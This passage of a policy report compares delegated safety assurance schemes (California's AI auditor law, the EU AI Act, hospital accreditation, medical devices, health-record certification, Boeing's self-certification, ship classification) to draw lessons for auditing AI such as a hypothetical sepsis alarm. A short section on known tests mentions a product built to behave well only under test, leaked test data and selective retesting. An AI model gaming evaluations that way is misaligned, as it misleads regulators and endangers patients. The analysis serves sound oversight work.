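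To register, an auditor pays an annual fee, lists its certifications and describes its procedures, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. It may black out trade secrets. The law does not require the agency to check whether the methods work, and the registry must carry a notice that listing is not an endorsement. An auditor with no accreditation can apparently register by leaving that line blank.

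Most of the law's substance lies in the duties that follow. Registered auditors must:

- have no financial or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though ordinary payment for the audit is allowed;
- refuse to audit their own work;
- keep people off an audit if they worked on its subject for the client in the previous 12 months;
- give the client a signed report covering the results, suggested fixes and anything they could not examine;
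- keep the supporting records for 10 years;
- let employees report violations without retaliation.

The duty to describe missing evidence is useful because if Lantern's developer withheld its records of missed cases, the auditor would have to say so in the report. But the report goes to the developer, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the hospitals that use Lantern.

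Legislators also weakened one safeguard. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

The penalties are modest. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fine of its own, but removal would be serious for an audit firm whose business depends on California.

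The law has separate provisions for licensed accountants. If they follow their profession's standards, it treats them as meeting its independence rules, and also its reporting rules if their reports cover the required subjects. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Accountants have a longer tradition of professional discipline than AI auditors, but the board's expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to tell whether an AI audit missed something technical.

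The law also requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". For much of AI they aren't, so the agency may only be able to judge an auditor's work against the auditor's own written procedure.

### What a supervisor has to keep

American agencies used private assessors for imported food, children's products and electrical equipment long before anyone proposed them for AI. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures, drew on that experience in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (Recommendation 2012-7, 2012). The recommendation, which has no legal force, advises agencies to compare outside assessment with doing the work themselves, and to demand more rigour and independence where a failure could seriously harm the public.

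An agency that delegates remains responsible for the result, so ACUS would have it keep several abilities:

- **Expertise.** The agency should consider, before it starts, whether it can supervise effectively and what that would cost.
- **Access to records.** Assessors can be required to disclose conflicts of interest, send results straight to the agency and announce the dates of their inspections so that officials can turn up.
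- **Backchecks.** The agency might audit a certain number of assessments each year, or buy products off the shelf and test them.
- **Power to suspend.** Assessors should know in advance what could get them removed, temporarily or permanently.
- **A way to hear complaints.** The agency can ask the original assessor to investigate, but has to make sure that somebody resolves the complaint.

The international standards can limit access to information about compliance because they often require assessors to keep clients' information confidential. ACUS therefore suggests that agencies add their own reporting rules, and that the public should be able to learn as much about compliance as if the government had done the inspecting. CHAI's rules for its testing companies would not have given the public that much access, because they let developers keep bad results private.

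The European and Californian laws give their supervisors rather different powers.

| What the supervisor needs | EU AI Act | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Notifying authorities must have enough competent staff | No requirement for the agency |
| Access to records | Notified bodies must supply their documentation on request | The agency may obtain information after a complaint |
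| Backchecks | Authorities can check products on the market, but the Act sets no share of assessments to repeat | None required |
| Power to suspend | Authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation | The agency can remove an auditor from the registry |
| Complaints | People can complain to market authorities about AI systems | People can report auditors online |

California's supervisor depends heavily on complaints. A nurse may notice that Lantern's alerts come late, but is unlikely to know that an auditor overlooked the problem, and the developer who received a lenient report has no reason to complain. Random rechecks would catch some of these cases. The agency may adopt regulations reasonably necessary to carry out the law, and has until 2029 to write them, but its fees can't exceed the reasonable cost of administering the law. It is unclear whether the agency could require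 rechecks and charge auditors for them.

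## Delegated safety checks in hospitals, medical devices and health software

Health regulators in the United States and Europe delegated inspections to private bodies long before anyone proposed doing so for AI, and in a few cases they have counted the problems those bodies missed. All four schemes below require the organisation being assessed to pay the assessor. They differ mainly in how much of the assessor's work the government repeats.

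| Scheme | Assessor | Who pays it | Who supervises it | What the supervisor repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals | Private accreditor | The hospital | Medicare's agency, using state inspectors | Until 2020, full inspections of a sample |
| Medical devices in Europe | Notified body | The manufacturer | A national authority | Checks on a sample of the body's files |
| Lower-risk medical devices in the US | Accredited reviewer | The manufacturer | The FDA | A review of every recommendation |
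| US health-record software | Authorised laboratory and certifier | The software vendor | The federal health IT office | Direct reviews when it sees a reason |

### Hospitals and deemed status

A US hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet federal health and safety conditions. It can let a state agency inspect it or pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. A hospital that chooses the accreditor gets deemed status, which means that CMS accepts the accreditation as proof that the hospital meets the conditions, and state inspectors stop visiting routinely. Accreditation lasts up to three years. About 3,500 hospitals had deemed status in fiscal 2021, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). The Joint Commission, which now also certifies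 how hospitals manage AI, had accredited 83% of them.

CMS examines an accreditor's standards, methods and finances before approving it. For decades it also had state inspectors fully reinspect some accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's inspection. The state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. If they found a "condition-level" deficiency, which substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care, CMS withdrew the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision until it fixed the problem.

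The disparity rate is the share of these resurveys in which the state found a serious deficiency and the accreditor had noted nothing comparable. Suppose state inspectors resurvey ten hospitals and find serious deficiencies at four. If the accreditor had noted all the serious deficiencies at one of the four but missed at least one at each of the other three, its disparity rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%.

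The table gives CMS's figures for fiscal 2019, the last full year of resurveys. The final column shows the misses divided by the number of facilities where the state found a serious problem. CMS uses a different denominator for its rate.

| Type of facility | Resurveys | State found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed one | Disparity rate | Misses as a share of deficient facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
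| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 75% |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 86% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |

When state inspectors found serious deficiencies, accreditors of hospitals and accreditors of home health agencies had both missed at least some of them seven times out of eight. But inspectors found far fewer serious deficiencies at home health agencies, mainly because a service that works in patients' homes has no building to inspect. As a result, the disparity rate for home health accreditors was a fifth of the rate for hospital accreditors. A government that ranked AI verifiers by disparity rate would likewise overrate those whose clients had the fewest serious problems.

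Between October 2019 and 4 March 2020, accreditors missed serious deficiencies in 18 of 40 hospital resurveys (45%). CMS then suspended the resurveys because of the pandemic and had not resumed them by June 2026, so the latest official rate is more than six years old.

An accreditor can object to the measure on several grounds, and CMS concedes some of them in its report. One missed deficiency makes the whole survey count as a failure. In early 2020 the Joint Commission had a 100% disparity rate at five psychiatric hospitals, although some of its findings at each one matched the state's. The samples are also small, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points for the 2019 hospital figure and about 15 for the 2020 figure. CMS assumes that any problem the state finds was already there during the accreditor's visit, but a hospital can change in 60 days. CMS also treats the state inspectors'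 findings as correct and gives an accreditor no credit for finding problems the inspectors overlooked.

The evidence is mixed on another possible defence, that many of the missed deficiencies concern buildings, including fire safety, rather than care. This was largely true of the Joint Commission's hospital surveys in early 2020, when its disparity rate was 35% for the physical environment and 8% for everything else. In the larger 2019 sample, the rates were 23% for the physical environment and 31% for everything else.

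These objections are good reasons not to read much into a change of a few points or a comparison of two accreditors. But even if accreditors could explain half of the 42 misses in 2019, they would still have overlooked something serious at 21 of the 48 deficient hospitals.

Accreditors did much better on measures that were easy to collect. CMS used to score them on tasks such as notifying hospitals of results promptly and keeping a database up to date, and their average scores from 2017 to 2019 ranged from 85% to 99%. In 2020, CMS acknowledged that these measures were administrative and did not assess how well accreditors inspected.

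### What CMS changed

In a fact sheet, CMS (2026) listed several concerns about accreditors. Some hospitals and other providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them over quality and safety problems. Some accreditors told facilities in advance when inspectors would arrive, against CMS policy. Accreditors also sold consulting services to the facilities they inspected, often just before an inspection. The National Center for Health Research argued in its *NCHR Comment on CMS Strengthening Oversight of Medicare Accrediting Organizations* that selling both accreditation and consulting undermined the integrity of accreditation.

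CMS had worried about the consulting for years. It opened an investigation after a *Wall Street Journal* article in 2017 and asked for public comments in 2018. The resulting rule, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), takes effect on 16 June 2027.

The rule restricts accreditors' paid consulting and bars their staff from involvement in inspections of facilities in which they or their close relatives have an interest. Under the consulting restrictions CMS proposed in 2024, an accreditor could not have advised a facility before its first inspection, during the 12 months before a repeat inspection or in response to a complaint. In a three-year cycle, the accreditor could still have sold advice for about two years to a hospital it would later inspect.

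CMS will also rely more on observing accreditors at work. State inspectors accompany the accreditor's team and score its skill, knowledge and methods. An accreditor with unacceptable scores must submit a correction plan, which becomes public. CMS tried these observations 30 times in fiscal 2019, paused them to improve the method and resumed them in 2024.

Direct observation spares the hospital a second inspection and avoids the argument about what changed in 60 days. It is a good test of inspectors' competence but not of their usual effort, because they know they are being watched. Unannounced backchecks, like those in Gujarat, are better for that. A supervisor of AI verifiers would probably want both.

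### Whether accredited hospitals do better

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected between 2014 and 2017, using records of about 4.2 million patients. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reports that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, though accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions within 30 days for 15 common conditions. Patients at Joint Commission-accredited hospitals did no better than patients at hospitals with a different private accreditor.

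The study can't show what accreditation causes, because hospitals choose whether to seek it. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, pointed out that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation (Advisory Board, 2018). We would expect such hospitals to do better anyway, so the similar results look bad for accreditation. But big hospitals may also treat sicker patients, and if the researchers could not fully adjust for that, it would hide a real benefit.

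The comparison is also between private and state inspection, because state inspectors visited the hospitals that had no private accreditation. The two may have helped patients equally, or neither may have helped. Similar outcomes are fairly reassuring for a government that only wants to know whether it can safely delegate inspection, but not for a hospital that pays extra for accreditation in the hope of saving lives.

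Pellegrini (2019), in a column on the American College of Surgeons' website, objected that researchers should study the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve. He cited a count of 170 published studies with statistical analysis, of which 135 favoured accreditation or certification and four were negative. His objection to the choice of outcomes is reasonable, but the count is weaker evidence because it weights small and large studies equally and does not rule out the possibility that better hospitals were more likely to seek accreditation.

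### Breast implants in Europe

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, made breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. This came to light in 2010, after thousands of women had received the implants, according to Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017). PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland, whose job under the European directive then in force was to examine the implants' design, audit PIP's quality system and visit periodically. PIP could pass all of these checks by listing medical silicone in its documents while using industrial silicone in its factory.

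Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland. A court in Frankenthal decided in 2013 that the company had not violated its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to *PIP case* by the law firm CMS. Also in 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable to French victims whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

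Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. The EU court ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies were "not under a general obligation to carry out unannounced inspections" (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). They also had no general duty to examine the devices themselves or the manufacturer's business records, but they did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect the people who end up with the device, but left national courts to decide whether those people could sue (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

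The national courts continued to disagree. The German court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The Paris ruling came more than ten years after the fraud was exposed, which limits how much the threat of lawsuits could have influenced an assessor at the time.

The EU court's reading left a gap that a dishonest manufacturer could exploit. A notified body had to look harder once it had evidence of a problem, but it was unlikely to find any if it announced its visits and looked mainly at documents. Testing a few implants bought from a clinic would have been a much better check. This kind of check is even simpler for software. An assessor could compare the copy of Lantern running in a hospital with the copy it had tested to find out whether the developer was selling a different version.

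### Stricter rules and fewer assessors

In 2017 the EU replaced the directive with a regulation, which has applied since 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of products. Experts from the European Commission and other member states help to vet each notified body, so a national authority can't on its own approve a weak one. Manufacturers still choose which notified body assesses them and pay its fees.

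Every notified body had to apply for designation again, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices they had sold for years. Too few bodies were ready in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, because it feared that hospitals would run short. In December 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the system further, for example by replacing the five-year expiry of certificates with periodic reviews.

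The delays meant that many devices stayed on sale under certificates from the old system, which had failed to detect PIP's fraud. The same could happen under the AI Act, whose notified bodies face a similar rush. Stricter vetting of assessors is worthwhile, but it can't protect people until enough assessors have passed.

### Outside reviewers for the FDA

The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Since a 1997 law, the maker of an eligible lower-risk device has been able to go to a private reviewer first:

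1. The manufacturer chooses and pays a reviewer that the FDA has accredited.
2. The reviewer examines the application, asks the manufacturer to fix any gaps, and recommends that the FDA clear or reject the device.
3. The FDA checks the recommendation, asks for more information if it needs it, and makes the final decision. The law gives it 30 days, not counting time spent waiting for answers.

The law bars third-party review of high-risk devices, permanent implants and devices that sustain life. The FDA can also remove a type of device from the program after a serious recall or other signs of danger, and it expects outside reviews to match its own, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (2025).

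Few manufacturers use the FDA's 510(k) third-party review program. *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* (Miller, Blanks and Yagi, 2023) reports that the program's share of applications fell from a peak of 9.3% in 2008 to 2.4% in 2020. The FDA accepted 67 applications through it in fiscal 2025, according to the agency's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026), and 43 in the first half of fiscal 2026, so use may be rising. Two of the nine reviewers the FDA lists handled 65 of the 67 applications in fiscal 2025, which leaves manufacturers little choice and would put the FDA in difficulty if it had to expel either one.

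The attraction of outside review was supposed to be speed. In 2002 the FDA reported that devices with outside reviews were cleared in an average of 77 days, 20% faster than comparable devices it reviewed alone, according to Healthcare Packaging's *More questions reported about medical device reviews*. In fiscal 2025 the average was 141 days from when the outside reviewer received the application, including the time manufacturers took to answer questions. The FDA's own part averaged 41 days, up from 29 the year before, and it met its 30-day limit in 71% of the cases it decided. Its report gives no matching figure for devices it reviews alone, so it does not show whether the scheme still saves time.

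The evidence on quality is mixed. Between October 2022 and March 2026, outside reviewers completed 233 recommendations, all of them to clear the device. The FDA agreed in 203 cases and rejected nine devices. Most of the other 21 applications were withdrawn. An innocent explanation for the reviewers' unanimous record is that they send weak applications back until the manufacturer has fixed them, and a manufacturer with a hopeless application may give up before the reviewer makes a recommendation. The nine rejections are more informative, because in each case a paid reviewer thought the device was ready for sale and the FDA disagreed. The FDA also had to ask for more information on about one in four applications.

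Some reviewers have given the FDA more obvious reasons for concern. One, Citech, advertised its reviews as "friendlier, less adversarial" than the FDA's, according to *FDA Weighing Future of Third Party Device Review*. In 2021 the agency expelled another, Accelerated Device Approval Services, for fraudulently misrepresenting the identity and qualifications of its final reviewer. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of recalls for devices with and without an outside review, which would be the most useful test of quality.

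The scheme's main difficulty is that the FDA saves little work if it checks everything the outside reviewers do. Repeating a review also means that the manufacturer has paid for a step that gains it little. But if FDA staff accept the reviewer's work unread, the decision rests with a firm that the manufacturer selected. Congress and the FDA have tried since 2017 to end routine repeat reviews, but Miller and colleagues report that these reviews became more common during the pandemic.

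Miller and colleagues want to expand the scheme. They suggest that the FDA could send whole categories of simple devices to outside reviewers, give those reviewers the training its own staff receive, and take back categories with high recall rates. These ideas would give reviewers steady work and more experience. Two other proposals are riskier. One would let reviewers sell regulatory advice behind an internal firewall, at a time when CMS is restricting a similar practice among hospital accreditors. The other would publish each reviewer's clearance rate so that reviewers could compete on it. Given what happened when vehicle-testing garages competed for drivers, a manufacturer with a doubtful product would probably choose the reviewer with the highest rate.

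### Health records and sixteen known drugs

In 2009 Congress offered doctors money to adopt electronic health records, provided that they used certified software. A doctor could receive up to $43,720 over five years from Medicare, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. No law required vendors to seek certification, but uncertified software was hard to sell. The government's offer therefore gave certifiers paying customers, whereas CHAI's laboratories never found any.

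A federal office writes the criteria and authorises private laboratories to do the testing and private certifiers to issue the certificates. One firm can both test and certify for the same vendor. The Drummond Group has done both for eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, since 2017, according to *Permenter v. eClinical Works LLC* (District Court, M.D. Georgia).

eClinicalWorks is also the best-known example of a vendor accused of cheating on the test. One criterion required software to send prescriptions using RxNorm, a standard list that gives each drug, formulation and dose its own code. The government published the test scripts in advance. The Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint in Intervention* alleges that the company read the scripts, identified the 16 drugs that the tester would use, and typed those 16 codes directly into the software instead of connecting it to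 the full list. The certifier ran the script and certified the product in July 2013.

In May 2015 the certifier tested the software again with the same script and the same 16 drugs. The software passed, although it still did not send RxNorm codes in ordinary use. That month Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City, sued eClinicalWorks on the government's behalf. In December 2016, after learning of the government's investigation, the company told the health department that it had not included the codes in prescriptions before August 2016.

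The company, its founders and three employees agreed in 2017 to pay about $155 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The settlement also covered claims about unreliable audit logs, drug-interaction checks and transfers of patient data, and about payments to customers who recommended the product. It involved no finding of liability. The company's chief executive described the settlement as recognition that the company had addressed the issues, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

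Drug codes affect patients. The complaint against eClinicalWorks quotes a notice in which the company warned customers that wrong codes, from a different coding system it used, could lead a pharmacy to dispense the wrong drug or strength. Some of the criteria were technical, and Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) suggested that the allegations arguably read like "hyper-technical critiques".

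### Why a known test is easy to pass

A test of a few items can stand in for a check of thousands only if the vendor can't tell which items the tester will choose. Because the list of 16 drugs was published, software could pass by handling only those 16. Testing 16 drugs picked at random on the day would have taken no longer, and software that could handle half of all drugs would have passed about once in 65,000 attempts (0.5¹⁶). To have an even chance of passing, it would have needed to handle about 96% of them.

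Repeating a known test doesn't help, as the 2015 retest showed. A vendor can also design a product to behave well only under test conditions. In RACmonitor's *eClinicalWorks $155 Million Settlement*, the health IT specialist Stanley Nachimson compared the case to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

Governments have good reasons to publish what they will test, since vendors need to know what to build and a secret standard is open to favouritism. But they can publish the criteria and the kind of test while keeping the test items secret. For Lantern, a laboratory could announce that it will measure how many sepsis cases the alarm catches six hours before a patient deteriorates, without releasing the patient records it will use.

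AI makes it more important to keep test records secret, because a model can learn the answers if the records end up in its training data, even if the developer didn't intend it. Unlimited retests are a problem even when the records stay secret. Suppose the standard requires an alarm to catch 75% of cases in a sample of 1,000, and Lantern's true rate is 74%. It would pass by luck about one time in four. If the developer could test it on five fresh samples and report only the best result, it would pass about three times in four. A laboratory therefore has to count and disclose failed attempts as well as guard its data.

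Even fresh test items would not reveal everything that goes wrong in use. In the eClinicalWorks case, Delaney, who knew the software but did not work for the company, exposed the problem. Delaney had a strong incentive to do so, and received about $30 million of the settlement. American law offers such rewards when a false statement costs the federal government money. A nurse who discovered that Lantern had cheated on a private laboratory's test would usually have no claim to a similar reward.

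### Certification after the settlement

The settlement required eClinicalWorks to hire an independent organisation for five years to assess how it controlled software quality. The organisation reported twice a year to both the company and the health department's inspector general, so the company could not keep bad findings to itself. The company also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and let them move their data to another vendor without penalty.

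These terms applied to only one company, and the certification programme as a whole had meanwhile begun to rely more on vendors' own claims. Under the 2015 edition of the criteria, a vendor could meet some requirements by declaring that its software complied, and the certifier had to accept the declaration without testing. The federal office can review products directly and suspend or end their certification, but it needs a reason to start a review.

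The Department of Justice later filed a similar complaint against another records vendor, NextGen Healthcare, also as part of a settlement. eClinicalWorks faces a second lawsuit, from three IT specialists who support medical practices that use its software. They allege that the company fraudulently obtained certification for a version certified from December 2017, about seven months after it settled the first case. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Georgia ruled for the company on part of the case but let the rest proceed. The plaintiffs cite an estimate that the government paid up to $388 million in incentives that it should not have paid.

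## Delegated safety checks in aviation, shipping, nuclear power, electrical goods and construction

In all of these health schemes, the assessor worked for a different organisation from the one it assessed. This is often not the case in American aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of Boeing and other manufacturers approve their employer's work on the FAA's behalf. Under the ISO/IEC definitions this is a first-party check, so it ought to be weaker than third-party assurance. Flying became extremely safe under this arrangement, but the arrangement also contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which investigators have examined in unusual detail.

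### How manufacturers certify for the FAA

An airliner needs several approvals before it carries passengers, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). A type certificate covers the design and a production certificate covers the factory. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design.

The FAA has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years. Under the present scheme, fully in force since 2009, it authorises a whole company, which maintains a unit of employees who act for the agency. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the process for a new design, which goes roughly like this:

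1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA settles which rules the design must meet.
2. The FAA decides which parts of the work to keep and which to delegate. It should keep anything new or critical to safety.
3. The manufacturer's engineers run tests and analyses to show that the design complies.
4. For delegated parts, a member of the company's unit judges that evidence on the FAA's behalf. An FAA engineer judges the rest.
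5. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and issues the type certificate.

The FAA and other countries' regulators delegate because the people who know most about a new plane usually work for the company that designed it. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. But each unit member answers to both the FAA, which grants their authority, and the manufacturer, which pays their salary and decides whether to promote them.

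The safety record is the best argument for the system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) put the worldwide rate of fatal airliner crashes at one per 2.5 to 3 million flights, averaged over five years. In more than ten years, one passenger had died in an accident on a U.S. airline.

Delegation does not fully explain this record. Engines, pilot training and air traffic control also improved, and the industry learns quickly from its failures. Airlines and repair stations must report serious malfunctions to the FAA, which looks for patterns and can order every operator to make a repair. No similar system covers sepsis alarms outside the FDA's remit. Still, the record is evidence against the claim that delegation to a company's own staff always ends badly.

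### What the FAA delegated on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down in those conditions. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

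The FAA delegated more of the certification to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 tasks (32%), according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. By November 2016, four months before the plane's approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87%). The international reviewers, who counted certification plans, put the initial share at about 40%. They also found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS and then delegated them.

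Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. It did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the extension. The software was also described across several documents, many of them revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that the FAA would probably have secured a safer design if it had been involved in certifying MCAS.

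### Expertise, pressure and missing information

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so the unit had more than 60 people for each FAA engineer. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some were new to the work. These technical staff had to audit the unit and also assess the certification work the FAA had not delegated.

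A supervisor in that position depends on the company to point out what deserves attention. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing staff decided not to emphasise MCAS as a new function because they feared higher costs and more demanding certification and pilot training. A unit member agreed, and the House investigators found no evidence that this person told the FAA. The FAA was supposed to keep novel features for itself, but it relied partly on the manufacturer to identify them.

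Some members of the unit also felt pressure from their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The international reviewers noted that members were expected to try to resolve difficulties inside the unit first. Members could contact FAA engineers directly on some technical points, but had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

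The most serious omission concerned how quickly pilots would react. Federal guidance assumed they would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Four unit members knew about the test, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a unit member asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. Boeing did not properly address the question, and the member did not take it to the FAA.

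Some of this was within the rules, because unit members had to judge whether a design complied with regulations but did not have to pass on every worrying fact they learned. A contract for testing AI could easily have the same gap. An assessor hired to check whether Lantern catches 75% of sepsis cases might have no duty to tell anyone if they noticed that nurses take 40 minutes to answer its alerts.

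In the House report, Democratic staff blamed excessive delegation and called the FAA a captured regulator. The international team, which included experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety, provided that the regulator stays engaged and supervises adequately. Both concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to supervise Boeing's work on it.

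Keeping the work inside government might not have been enough. The House investigators also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, including one about the MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of the agency's aircraft certification staff, 56% thought outside influence on the FAA was affecting safety.

Penalties were too small to have much effect. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 FAA investigations and risked another $24 million if it did not improve. The company had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period when most of the violations occurred.

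### The 2020 law and the 2024 panel

Congress had been pushing the other way. A 2018 law told the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. Elias reports that Congress repealed two of that law's main provisions on the subject in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The new act also made several changes to delegation:

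- The FAA may not delegate certification of a new or unusual design feature in a critical component, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*.
- The FAA approves the members of each unit individually, a rule that the U.S. Code applies to people selected since January 2022.
- FAA safety advisers keep in touch with unit members throughout a project, and supervisors who interfere with them can face civil penalties, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* explains.

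In September 2022 the FAA added a policy requiring companies to investigate every allegation of interference and report the results. The policy also let unit members speak freely to the agency's certification officials at any time, which directly addresses the barriers the international reviewers described.

The act also ordered an outside review of Boeing. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and published 27 findings in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. Boeing had moved the unit away from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson for its members. The panel thought the reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions on pay and furloughs. In practice, some engineers still reported to their old supervisors. A supervisor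 who set an engineer's pay could also take part in the annual audit of the engineer's work for the FAA.

Boeing gave the panel no measurements showing whether the changes had worked. The panel also heard that experienced people were leaving both Boeing's unit and the FAA, a problem that independence rules cannot solve. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for the Design* (2024) accepted all 53 recommendations.

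### What Boeing may certify again

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began a trial in which Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that its findings about production quality over eight months were comparable to Boeing's. Three days later, Boeing resumed issuing the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes.

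The trial was a sensible way to decide. If Boeing's inspectors had been lenient, they would probably have found fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA found in its own. But Boeing knew that the agency was comparing the results, so the trial is weaker evidence of how its inspectors will behave in five years. Comparing findings also can't reveal a fault that both sets of inspectors tend to miss.

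Such a fault caused a panel to blow off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The FAA was issuing all the MAX's airworthiness certificates when that plane left the factory, but an inspector looking at the finished cabin could not have seen the bolts, whether employed by the FAA or Boeing. The accident supports the FAA's 2025 argument that delegating the final certificates would let it send more inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

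Restoring this authority did not reverse the 2020 reforms. An airworthiness certificate confirms that Boeing built a plane according to the approved design, and the approved design of both planes that crashed had a dangerous flaw. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the FAA has also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 a month to 47. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that the FAA approved the largest version in October after thousands of hours of test flights.

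### Ships and the societies that class them

Shipping uses outside assessors, but the shipowner chooses and pays them. Classification societies write technical rules for hulls and machinery and inspect ships against them. Insurers started the oldest, Lloyd's Register, in the eighteenth century to find out which ships were likely to sink. Today's societies also work for flag states, the countries where owners register their ships. Many flag states have few inspectors of their own, so they authorise the societies to carry out the safety inspections that international treaties require.

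An owner can therefore choose both the assessor and the government that supervises it. If one classification society demands expensive steel repairs, the owner can move the ship to another. A flag state that supervises strictly may lose registration fees to one that doesn't. Countries whose coasts are polluted when a ship spills oil have no say in either choice.

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had classed it. Weeks earlier, a RINA surveyor had noticed corrosion but postponed closer measurements until January. Three years later the *Prestige*, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas and classed by the American Bureau of Shipping, sank off Spain with a much larger cargo.

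The courts were slow and reached different results, as they did over breast implants. In 2012, France's highest court upheld RINA's criminal conviction for the pollution. The same year, an American appeal court rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping because Spain had not shown that the bureau had been reckless.

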